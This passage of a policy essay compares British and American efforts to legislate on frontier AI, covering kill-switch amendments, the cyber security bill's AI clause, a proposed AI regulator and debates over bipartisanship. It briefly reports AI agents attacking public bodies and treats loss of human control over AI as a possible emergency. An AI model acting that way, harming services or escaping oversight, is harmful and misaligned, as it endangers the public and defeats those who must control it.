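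Alex Sobel went further in June. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the clause he proposed with the group's help, which had the support of more than ten MPs from several parties. The full text is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the debate. It would have allowed regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, if all of these conditions held:

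- Something had compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the bill covers.
- An AI system in a data centre had caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The problem was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days and report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including superintelligence.

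The American AI Kill Switch Act puts its main duty on developers, while Sobel put his on data centres. His choice makes sense in Britain, where most of the developers are foreign, because a minister can more easily enforce a rule against a data centre in Slough than against a company in San Francisco. But the power would not have covered a model running in Virginia, even if it was attacking a British hospital over the internet.

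MPs voted on three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). One, a Liberal Democrat call for a strategy on Britain's dependence on foreign technology, lost by 77 votes to 255. Sobel's clause did not become part of the bill.

The government's view changed over the following months, as AI agents from American companies attacked public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could protect essential services against a loss of control over AI (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled its own amendment in the Lords. Peers had already been pressing for more. Amendment papers from UK Parliament show that Beeban Kidron and the Liberal Democrat Lord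 Clement-Jones asked whether the bill covered AI products at all. UK Parliament also lists his proposal to give the AI Security Institute powers of inspection and enforcement.

Critics of the government's clause disagree about what it does. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article on the opinion site UnHerd, that it gives ministers very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" and come under the rules. Smith also objects that ministers introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it.

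Miller, chief technology officer of a security firm, thinks the clause does too little. *Cyber security* describes it as a power to gather information after someone loses "oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would not have to report near misses, though these are the best early warning. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, pressed the minister to name an incident the clause would cover, and he replied that he might need to send her an answer later.

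Both descriptions may be fair, because the clause leaves much to later decisions. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that regulations and a consultation with industry will follow. Parliament usually cannot amend regulations, so a minister could use them to impose substantial duties on developers, or to do very little, without another bill.

The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and peers were due to take up the Commons' response on December 7. The AI clause was still in the bill. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham promised to pass the bill and to add a review of whether it should also cover government services.

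### The committee's bill and the ministers' answer

In November the Commons business committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, asked for a separate law in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, an association for technology lawyers, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator distinct from the AI Security Institute. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

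The committee based its case on ten weaknesses in current safeguards. For example, nobody has a legal right to examine a developer's models. Companies judge for themselves whether their systems meet safety thresholds, and those thresholds differ from firm to firm. Former employees described contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. Some models cannot be recalled once people have copied them widely.

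| Proposal (2026) | Who would have to comply | When it would apply | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's clause, June | Data centres in Britain | During an AI emergency | Order a shutdown |
| Government clause, October | Regulated services, and perhaps the developers that supply them | After an incident with an AI agent | Demand information, and perhaps inspect and test |
| Business committee's bill, November | Developers of high-risk systems | From training onwards | Pause training, forbid a release or suspend a service |

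The regulator the committee proposed would be about as strong as the one in Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which developers would need approval before releasing a model. But the committee presented it as help for business. It estimated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It also argued that firms would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, and that Britain could export its skill in testing. This economic case is a sensible way to approach MPs who mostly discuss AI in economic terms, and it gives Conservatives a reason to support the bill.

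Ministers have given several reasons for not writing such a bill. At Labour's autumn conference Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought his copyright claim overstated the law. Developers can license their training material, and those who copy without permission usually face a civil claim from the owner. Days later Narayan told an audience that "we will legislate wherever necessary", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an AI bill, the government would not commit to one, according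 to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the clearest explanation in early December. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his argument that no single country could legislate for a technology whose most advanced development is in the United States and China. He had been asked whether the law should force developers to accept independent tests, as the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had suggested the day before. Reynolds replied that such a law might cut Britain off from the best models, which would be "counterproductive".

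Smith cites some evidence on the risk to access, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The EU has a law on frontier models and Britain does not, so such a law could lead companies to delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred, though other European rules may account for some of the difference. Going without a law doesn't guarantee access. In June, as Onwurah reminded MPs, the American government withdrew foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

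The AI Security Institute has more to lose than ordinary customers if AI companies object to a British law. It examines the newest models before release with the companies' permission, which they could withdraw. Narayan described weeks of talks with them and the American government to keep this arrangement. The business committee sees the same dependence as a reason to legislate, and wants access to be a legal right.

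Burnham's aims are close to the committee's. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that he wants the G20 to adopt in a "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and powerful systems should be kept from people who would misuse them. Byrne's committee wants to make much of this compulsory in Britain and said that international talks should not delay safeguards at home.

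### Where the parties and their voters stand

The Conservatives have no single clear position on a frontier AI law. Their shadow minister wanted the cyber bill to cover AI incidents months before Labour did, and Lord Holmes wants a new AI authority. Lord Markham, who speaks for the party in the Lords, stresses winning the AI race. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, welcomed the cyber bill in June and said that governments of both parties had failed to face up to hostile technology. His tone was friendlier than the one most Republicans in Congress take toward Democratic technology bills, although he had not been asked to support a regulator.

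The Liberal Democrats are more consistently in favour of regulation. Victoria Collins, speaking for them in the June debate, welcomed the bill but complained that it left out manufacturers, food retailers, councils and elections. She also wanted compulsory testing of computer systems, standard labels for AI content, and less dependence on American suppliers. In the Lords, Clement-Jones wants to give the AI Security Institute legal powers. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake led a Commons debate on AI risks on November 19 and called for common international standards.

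Reform UK's position on AI regulation is the hardest to determine, which matters because the party has led the polls. In 2025 it promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, the Conservative law that makes platforms protect users from harmful content, saying it threatened free speech. No Reform MP was on ControlAI's list, and the party's leader, Nigel Farage, is an old ally of Trump. This suggests that Reform would oppose an AI regulator, but the evidence is weak, since Josh Hawley shares its complaints about online censorship and has written one of the stricter American AI bills.

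British voters strongly supported safety rules before ministers and opposition parties had said much about them. In a January 2025 YouGov poll paid for by the campaign group ControlAI, 87% of British adults backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. The questions did not mention a cost.

The 87% figure limits how far the parties' supporters could have disagreed. If a quarter of all adults supported one party, and they included all of the 13% who did not back the law, 12 of that party's 25 points, or 48% of its supporters, would still have been in favour. The 13% were surely spread more evenly than that, so most supporters of each large party probably backed the law. The same cannot be inferred for the ban on superintelligence, because the 40% who did not support it could include all of a large party's supporters.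 In the American poll with the most similar question, most supporters of both parties wanted stricter regulation.

### Why Westminster looks less partisan

Members of Congress mostly divide by party over AI. At Westminster the clearest division is between ministers and the people who want them to legislate, including Labour's own Byrne, Onwurah and Sobel. Several differences between the countries could explain this.

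British ministers control Parliament's agenda. They first left AI-specific provisions out of the cyber bill, then added a clause of their own. When Burnham took office, he broke up the science department and gave AI to a minister who attends cabinet, Pinsent Masons reports, without asking Parliament. Governments can mostly avoid votes on frontier AI if they want to, which explains why few votes have divided the parties. It does not explain why the parties' speeches are so similar, because ministers also control the timetable on immigration and energy, and the parties fight bitterly about both. If the parties came to fight as bitterly about AI while ministers kept the same powers, agenda control would look like a minor cause of the current lack of conflict.

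The number of parties may also matter. Trump blamed Democrats for the fear of AI, and they were the only other party that could win. A British leader who did the same would have to choose among several opponents, and voters who disagreed would have several other parties to vote for. ControlAI's list spans eight parties, which is consistent with this explanation. But the climate consensus broke partly because Reform was taking voters from the Conservatives, so extra parties can also destroy an agreement. The explanation would fail if parties split into a left that wanted AI laws and a right that opposed them, since two blocs would behave much like two parties. There may be an early sign of this split, as the Conservatives and Reform won 19% of Commons seats in 2024 but supplied 7% of the MPs on the list.

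Leaders in the two countries give voters very different cues. On November 30, eleven weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, Burnham told MPs that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. British voters also hear warnings from people outside party politics. The intelligence chief Metreweli called for independent tests, and King Charles hosted AI developers at Dumfries House and later launched principles that companies including Nvidia had agreed. Conservatives can agree with either of them without siding with Labour. Republicans who worry about AI could cite company heads and researchers, but their president spoke against them.

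Still, leaders' words cannot be the original cause of the difference, because members of Congress had split before Trump's posts and Westminster was fairly calm before Burnham became prime minister. Lee's research also suggests that Burnham's campaign would push his opponents away, as presidents' campaigns do in the Senate. If Badenoch or Farage responds in 2027 by calling the danger exaggerated, that would show that having a worried prime minister does not prevent partisanship. Burnham and Trump also differ less on legislation than in what they say, since both have relied on voluntary commitments from the companies.

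The location of the developers seems the best supported of these explanations for why ministers hesitate. American politicians argue about whether to restrain a domestic industry that competes with China's. In Britain most of the companies are foreign, and ministers fear that these companies will withhold their products. Google DeepMind, in London, is the main exception. Any party in office would face the same problem, which helps to explain why Labour ended up near the Conservative position of 2023. The California case is a reason not to rely on this explanation too much, because Democrats there wrote some of the first frontier AI laws for companies based in the state. If the explanation is right, British parties should behave alike in government. A Conservative or Reform government that scrapped Labour's AI clause while just as dependent on American models would be evidence against it.

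Donors probably matter least. The two American networks spent more than $100 million between them by their own count. British law caps a party's national spending at about £34 million in the year before a general election, and a campaign group outside the parties at well under £1 million, so nobody could legally run such a campaign there. That might leave British MPs less afraid of writing an AI law than American legislators are after Alex Bores's defeat. But Congress divided before most of the money arrived, and both networks supported candidates from both parties. British law has traditionally limited spending more tightly than gifts, and the cryptocurrency investor Christopher Harborne gave Reform £9 million in 2025. If an AI investor gave a party that much and the party then turned against regulation, donors would be a stronger explanation.

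AI companies can influence British ministers without donating, because being able to offer access to their models gives them more bargaining power than donations would. Burnham phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before he spoke to MPs, and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

### Has Britain simply not voted yet?

A sceptic could say that there is no difference between Westminster and Washington to explain. MPs have never had to vote, under instructions from their whips, on a bill that put binding duties on frontier developers. On this view, the eight parties on ControlAI's list agree because they have given up nothing by agreeing, and a real bill would divide them as quickly as it divided Americans.

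Several votes support the sceptic. Most of California's Republican senators seem to have turned against SB 53 once it included duties on developers. Collins said the Liberal Democrats' call for a strategy on foreign technology had "support from across the House", but it won only five more votes than her party has MPs. When Kidron's amendments on copyright disclosure reached the Commons in 2025, Conservatives and Liberal Democrats voted to keep them and Labour voted to remove them.

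The copyright votes were clearly partisan, but the Conservatives were on the side of stricter rules. In government they had declined to legislate on AI, and in opposition they supported a binding duty that Labour ministers disliked. A whipped vote on frontier AI could follow the same pattern, with the opposition demanding more than ministers offer. That would make debates angry but would not stop a law, and it might strengthen one. A strong Labour bill would be riskier for supporters of AI legislation, because the opposition would then have to choose between supporting the government and attacking regulation.

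Congress is the best evidence against the view that British parties seem less divided only because MPs have not voted on binding safety duties for frontier developers. Congress has not voted on such duties either, but NOTUS found its members divided in their public statements and the bills they sponsored. If British MPs were equally divided, their speeches should already show it. Instead, a Conservative shadow minister asked for AI incident reports, and a former Conservative AI minister signed a call for binding rules.

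The comparison is rough because nobody has classified MPs the way NOTUS classified members of Congress. Signing ControlAI's list is a much stricter test than making a critical statement, since most MPs who worry about AI have not signed. On these measures, the party gap is smaller in Britain. Labour MPs were about two and a half times as likely as Conservatives to sign, while Democrats were at least four times as likely as Republicans to be critics.

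The Online Safety Act is the nearest British precedent for a binding technology law with whipped votes. The Conservative government introduced it, and Labour supported its aims but complained that it was too weak. That agreement on the principle lasted through years of debate and two changes of prime minister, and Parliament passed the Act in 2023. Reform then promised to repeal it. If Labour brings in the committee's bill next year, the Conservatives could well support the principle and argue over the details, as Labour did with online safety, but Reform has less reason to do so.

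## Should AI safety be kept out of party politics?

In May 2026 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had done so in Biden's, published a joint article calling for tighter export controls on chips and compulsory safety audits of frontier models. AI Law Wiki (2026) quotes them as writing that they "disagree on plenty" but that AI deserves "a careful and bipartisan government response". Many advocates of AI safety legislation go further and want to keep the subject out of partisan conflict altogether. Their argument has five premises:

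- Rules on frontier AI must outlast changes of government.
- Laws that one party passes alone are easier to undo.
- Parties make deals more easily when the public pays little attention.
- A cross-party law is worth having even if it is weaker.
- Advocates can influence whether the issue becomes partisan.

### Rules that survive an election

Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. Donald Trump revoked it the day he returned to office. In June 2025 his Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the institute's mission changed from advancing "the science of AI safety" to policies that "evaluate and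 enhance U.S. innovation". Congress did not vote on either change because neither the order nor the institute was based on a statute.

Companies also have less reason to comply with a law they expect to be repealed. The political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, in a project report on the research database Grantome, argue that rational people will not invest in complying with a law that they expect Congress to rescind or revise. Suppose a developer can either spend $60 million up front on a testing team or pay fines of $20 million a year. The team is cheaper if the developer expects the law to last five years, but if it expects repeal after two, paying the fines saves it $20 million.

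People who expect very fast AI progress have less reason to care whether a law lasts. Rob Wiblin, host of a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks companies may fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. He says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 2027 and 2028 may be the most important years for AI ever. If so, a strong rule that lasted two years might be worth more than a modest one that lasted 20. A lasting rule could also be a bad one. For example, hardly anyone drafting a law in 2022 would have thought to cover swarms of AI agents breaking into public websites.

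But even an emergency law needs officials who can carry it out, so Charlie Bullock wants the federal government to start practising early. An agency that Congress set up in 2027 would face a new president in January 2029, which is soon even by Wiblin's standards. Bullock wants the agency to write the detailed rules so that it can revise them as the technology changes. On this view, the agency has to last even if the particular tests it requires are replaced.

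### Who undoes laws, and when

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that they were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that created them. Lewis (2002) found that 62% of government agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that agencies were more likely to be abolished when their opponents gained power. A new AI regulator might not be permanent either.

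These findings show that hostile successors matter, but not that bipartisan support makes a law safer. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found something closer to the opposite. Laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than those from strong, unified coalitions, which could write their preferences firmly into the text. Congress also amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government.

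Their result needs careful reading, because an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. They also measured diversity by divided government and disagreement between the House and the Senate, rather than by how many members of each party voted for a bill. Still, any AI law that Trump and a Democratic Congress agreed on in 2027 would be in the group they found less stable.

Outright repeal is rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead, in *Congress in Reverse*, sorted every bill introduced over 60 years into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Someone writing a new law can add provisions to win over doubtful members, but a repeal can only restore the previous policy. Repeal succeeds most often when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. After winning Congress in 1994, for example, Republicans ended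 the national speed limit and the main federal cash welfare programme. One party's control of the whole government only weakly predicted repeal. According to Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*, the risk of repeal is greatest in a law's first ten years and then drops sharply.

The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, is the usual counterexample to the claim that one-party laws don't last. It passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote. Republicans campaigned on repeal for years, and in 2017 they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. But the Senate rejected their last bill by 51 to 49 when three Republicans voted against it. Republicans later cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Ragusa and Birkhead attribute the law's survival partly to Republicans' disagreement over what to do. By 2017, millions of people also stood to lose their insurance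 if the law was repealed.

An AI safety law would have fewer defenders than a health care law that benefits millions of patients. Repealing it would save a few very rich companies a lot of money and expose everyone else to a small extra risk that they could not see. Auditors would lobby to keep their fees, and developers that had already paid for compliance might oppose repeal because they did not want cheaper rivals.

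The 2025 tax law is a small test of whether cross-party votes help a law survive. Republicans used it to end early many of the clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, which no Republican had voted for in 2022. They also used it to increase a tax credit from the CHIPS Act, a law subsidising semiconductor factories that 17 Republican senators had supported that same summer. Ragusa had given both laws a good chance of surviving because Republican districts benefited from each. The laws' subjects may explain the difference better than the votes do, since Trump likes factories and dislikes wind farms. But the difference fits research finding that a party must be united to repeal a law. Republicans who vote for an AI law in 2027 would make it harder for their party to unite against it later, though votes from members about to retire would offer little protection.

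### Deals that nobody hears about

Matthew Yglesias and his colleague Simon Bazelon set out their theory of a "Secret Congress" in the newsletter Slow Boring (2021). Despite its reputation for gridlock, Congress kept passing substantial laws with large majorities from both parties. In the last two years of Obama's presidency, it rewrote federal schools policy, overhauled the Department of Veterans Affairs and banned plastic microbeads in cosmetics. In 2020 it put $35 billion into clean energy research and cut the use of a potent greenhouse gas, in legislation that nobody described as a climate bill.

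Yglesias and Bazelon explain the pattern by who gets the credit. Members of the minority party believe, correctly, that a popular and well-known law helps the president, and their primary voters may punish them for helping him. On an obscure bill, nobody is tracking who gets the credit, so they can vote for what they think is sensible. The theory also draws on Lee's finding that the parties become more divided over whatever a president champions. Advocates who lack the votes to win alone should therefore avoid partisan labels and educate congressional staff instead of "launching a hashtag campaign".

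Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* suggests that a bill's obscurity may be a result of bipartisan agreement rather than its cause, since reporters may ignore bills when there is no fight to cover. The 2021 infrastructure law got constant coverage and still won the votes of 19 Republican senators.

The events of September 2026 are harder for the theory to explain. Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, members of Congress had started several new cross-party efforts on AI. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus for AI small businesses that also aims to start work on federal rules. Solender reported that the warnings had also revived older cross-party bills. Public attention to frontier safety rose very quickly, though the policy writer Anton Leicht had earlier seen no obvious way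 for that to happen. "Counting on salience to directly increase odds of frontier policy is mistaken," he had written in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*.

Yglesias and Bazelon's defenders can answer that the alarm produced bills but no laws. Six days after the resignation, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Later that month, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) described lawmakers who were under growing pressure but agreed on little. The most promising Senate bill, by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, was already in draft when the alarm began, and its sponsors' talks stalled within three weeks. The attention was also somewhat partisan from the start. At least 22 elected leaders answered Coxon's post within a day by calling for legislation, and most were Democrats, according to *The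 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (The Big Picture, 2026).

So public alarm seems to get members to write bills but rarely to agree on a text. Advocates can no longer keep AI as a whole out of public attention. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The theory is still useful for individual provisions, because few voters will ever hear about a paragraph on CAISI's budget in a defence bill.

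### How weak is too weak

Bullock described the first Obernolte–Trahan draft as a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Preemption of state laws was the best-known concession, but the draft also had other gaps. Auditors could assess whether a developer's precautions were adequate, but the draft did not make clear what would happen if they weren't. It protected employees who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who warned of something dangerous but legal, even though much of the work that worries safety researchers is legal.

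A weak law could be worse than none if it used up Congress's willingness to act. The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made that complaint about the bill Anthropic circulated in October, warning of "forestalling stronger regulation in future". Under that draft, the evaluators who check a company's models could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said the company will revise the wording on overriding state laws.

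Supporters of compromise reply that Congress can strengthen a weak law later. Bullock thinks that even a badly run programme would leave legal powers in place for future officials who took the risks more seriously. The history of American drug law partly supports him. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned mislabelled medicines but did not require companies to test them. In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, and the agency that had enforced the old law enforced the new one.

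That improvement took 32 years and many deaths, however. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which passed with votes from both parties, is a worse precedent. It set such demanding conditions for banning a chemical that in 1991 a court threw out most of an asbestos ban, and Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016.

Whether a weak AI law would lead to stronger regulation therefore depends on a few clauses. If the law gives a regulator the power to write rules, the regulator can raise standards without a new vote. If the law lets states set stricter requirements, they can act while Congress waits. An expiry date pushes Congress to revisit the law, though it also gives opponents a chance to let it lapse. Advocates could accept much weaker requirements in the first year to keep those clauses.

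Bipartisan support does not always make a bill weaker. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three frontier AI bills under consideration in early December, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. They add that "one Republican backer does not equal passage". Maloy's support shows what one unusual Republican will accept, but a law would need the support of several much more typical ones.

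### How much advocates control

*Preventing AI Safety Politicization* offers suggestions to effective altruists, whose movement has funded much of the work on AI risk. It draws on issues that mostly escaped party conflict, including the ozone layer, nuclear arms control and aviation safety. It recommends that advocates use plain language, appeal to shared concerns such as future generations, present the problem as technical where they can, and keep it away from existing culture wars.

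Word choice may explain less of the success on ozone than this advice implies. Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases that damage the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of those gases, had come to support international limits. The president and the main company both sided with the scientists. With AI, the companies disagree about which rules they want, and the president has called the danger a hoax.

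Safety researchers cannot stop party strategists from trying to make AI a partisan issue, however carefully they choose their own words. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that the group Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million on midterm candidates who favoured more regulation, is starting a $1.1 million research project on how Democrats should talk to voters about AI. Its leaders see a chance to make Democrats the party of guardrails.

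Advocates do control whose support they seek, which candidates they fund and what else they attach to a safety bill. Some Republicans are open to persuasion. Ron DeSantis, the outgoing governor of Florida, has distanced himself from Trump's position on AI. Hashim and colleagues note that Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill, has written that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Advocates can help such Republicans by giving them a bill they can defend to their voters. This gives advocates much less influence than the question implies, but a few members may decide a Senate vote.

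### The case for a party fight

In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association, chaired by E. E. Schattschneider, argued that American parties were too alike and too loosely organised, and that voters could hold a government responsible only if each party offered a distinct programme and carried it out after winning. On this view, voters lose control over a subject that is taken out of party politics.

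James Curry, whose work with Lee shows that most lawmaking is bipartisan, accepts part of this. He told the University of Maryland that bipartisanship "makes it difficult for voters to accurately assign credit or blame". If a cross-party testing law failed to prevent a disaster, each party could blame the clauses the other had asked for.

A former technology adviser in the Biden White House, who helped draft the executive order, explains the fate of Biden's AI policies differently. Writing for The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, the adviser recalls that officials were "participating in a policy project while failing to cohere around a political one". Few Americans then knew much about AI, so the work had no real public mandate. If that is right, the order was easy to revoke mainly because few voters would miss it, and more Republican goodwill might not have saved it. The ACA's survival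 fits this account better than it fits the argument for staying out of party politics.

Several writers want Democrats to act on that lesson. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, complain that few leaders are taking a strong stand. Common Dreams' *Will Democrats Finally Get Real About AI?* (2026) criticises the party for relying on "commissions, task forces, and studies" when the public wants clear rules. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a party conference after the midterms that they were "watching the birth of a new political issue". Karthik Ganapathy of Tomorrow Together said of the Republicans, "I'd rather be us than them."

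Competition could even push both parties towards stricter rules. Most Republican voters already want them, so a Republican politician who fears losing a seat over AI has a reason to support them, and Moran's article appeals to that fear. But Republican voters might turn against the rules instead. In the experiments on party cues, people often changed their view of a policy to match their party's, and a loud Democratic campaign would lead Republicans to see AI regulation as a Democratic policy. Shor himself called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation, and a Democratic campaign to claim the issue could weaken that agreement.

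A party with a majority can also sometimes achieve more alone. Democrats in California and New York had enough seats to pass frontier AI laws without Republican help. The case for acting alone is stronger in Britain, where Labour has a large majority, promised binding rules in its manifesto and could pass them next year. Waiting for Conservative agreement would only delay a law that ministers could write now.

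Democrats in Congress can't act alone until January 2029 at the earliest. They would have to win the presidency, keep both chambers, and either find 60 senators or end the filibuster. They would also need to agree with one another, and The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027* (2026) describes a party split over which bill to support. Critics such as Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argue that "legislative humility" should stop Congress from overriding the states.

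### A choice for Congress in 2027

Suppose Democratic leaders must choose in 2027 between two bills. The broad one requires government approval before a company releases a frontier model. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but Trump would veto this one. Overriding the veto would require votes from at least 11 Republican senators and dozens of House Republicans.

The narrow bill has Republican sponsors and covers things that many members of both parties already support. Wiblin suggests requiring companies to protect their models' weights from Chinese theft, which he thinks could win 70, 80 or even 90 Senate votes. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches, but thinks they might also attract large majorities. Leaders could put such measures, along with money for CAISI, into a defence or funding bill that Trump would find hard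 to veto.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* also favors a narrow bill, but mainly out of distrust of the executive. It calls for a clear threshold before officials can act against a model, such as the one in Anthropic's draft, which refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. It also says the government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though they might then struggle to convince their own voters that the result was enough.

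The example below uses invented figures to show what the choice depends on. Each year with the narrow law in force is worth one point, and each year with the broad law is worth five. In 2027 the narrow bill is certain to pass and the broad one is certain to fail, but Democrats may get another chance to pass the broad law in 2029. The last column gives the total expected points for the eight years from 2027 to 2034.

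| Bill that Congress chooses in 2027 | Effect on the broad law's chances | Chance of a broad law in 2029 | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | None | 30% | 15.2 |
| Narrow | Congress considers the matter closed | 10% | 10.4 |
| Broad, vetoed | None | 30% | 9.0 |
| Broad, vetoed | The veto rallies voters | 50% | 15.0 |

In the first row, the narrow law earns 2 points in 2027 and 2028. After that, a 30% chance of 30 points from the broad law and a 70% chance of 6 from the narrow one add an expected 13.2. If neither bill affects what happens in 2029, the narrow one is clearly better. The broad bill is better only if the veto helps a lot and the narrow law also reduces pressure on Congress. If the veto helps but the narrow law doesn't reduce that pressure, the two are about equal.

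So the case for the vetoed bill depends largely on the fear that a modest law would end the debate. That fear is reasonable for a law like Anthropic's October draft, which would override state rules and give the regulator no way to raise its standards. It is much less reasonable for a law that lets states keep making rules and lets the regulator raise its standards. Congress will also find it harder to treat the subject as finished as AI gets better at hacking.

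Leaders could also pass the narrow measures first and hold the vote on the broad bill in 2028. Voters would then know before the election who had opposed the broad bill, and its sponsors would have a finished text ready. In the example, this sequence would be worth 20 points if the veto rallied voters and the narrow law had not reduced the pressure. The reverse order looks worse, because an early veto fight would make the narrow bill's Republican sponsors choose between their bill and Trump before it had passed.

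The example counts every year equally, but Wiblin thinks that the next two years matter most and that narrow measures will not be enough to get through them safely. He expects a supermajority for stronger rules only after an incident at least as shocking as the recent ones, and wants legislators to draft those rules now, while they have time to think. Until Congress acts, he hopes that California will, but it could do so only if the narrow federal law did not override state laws.
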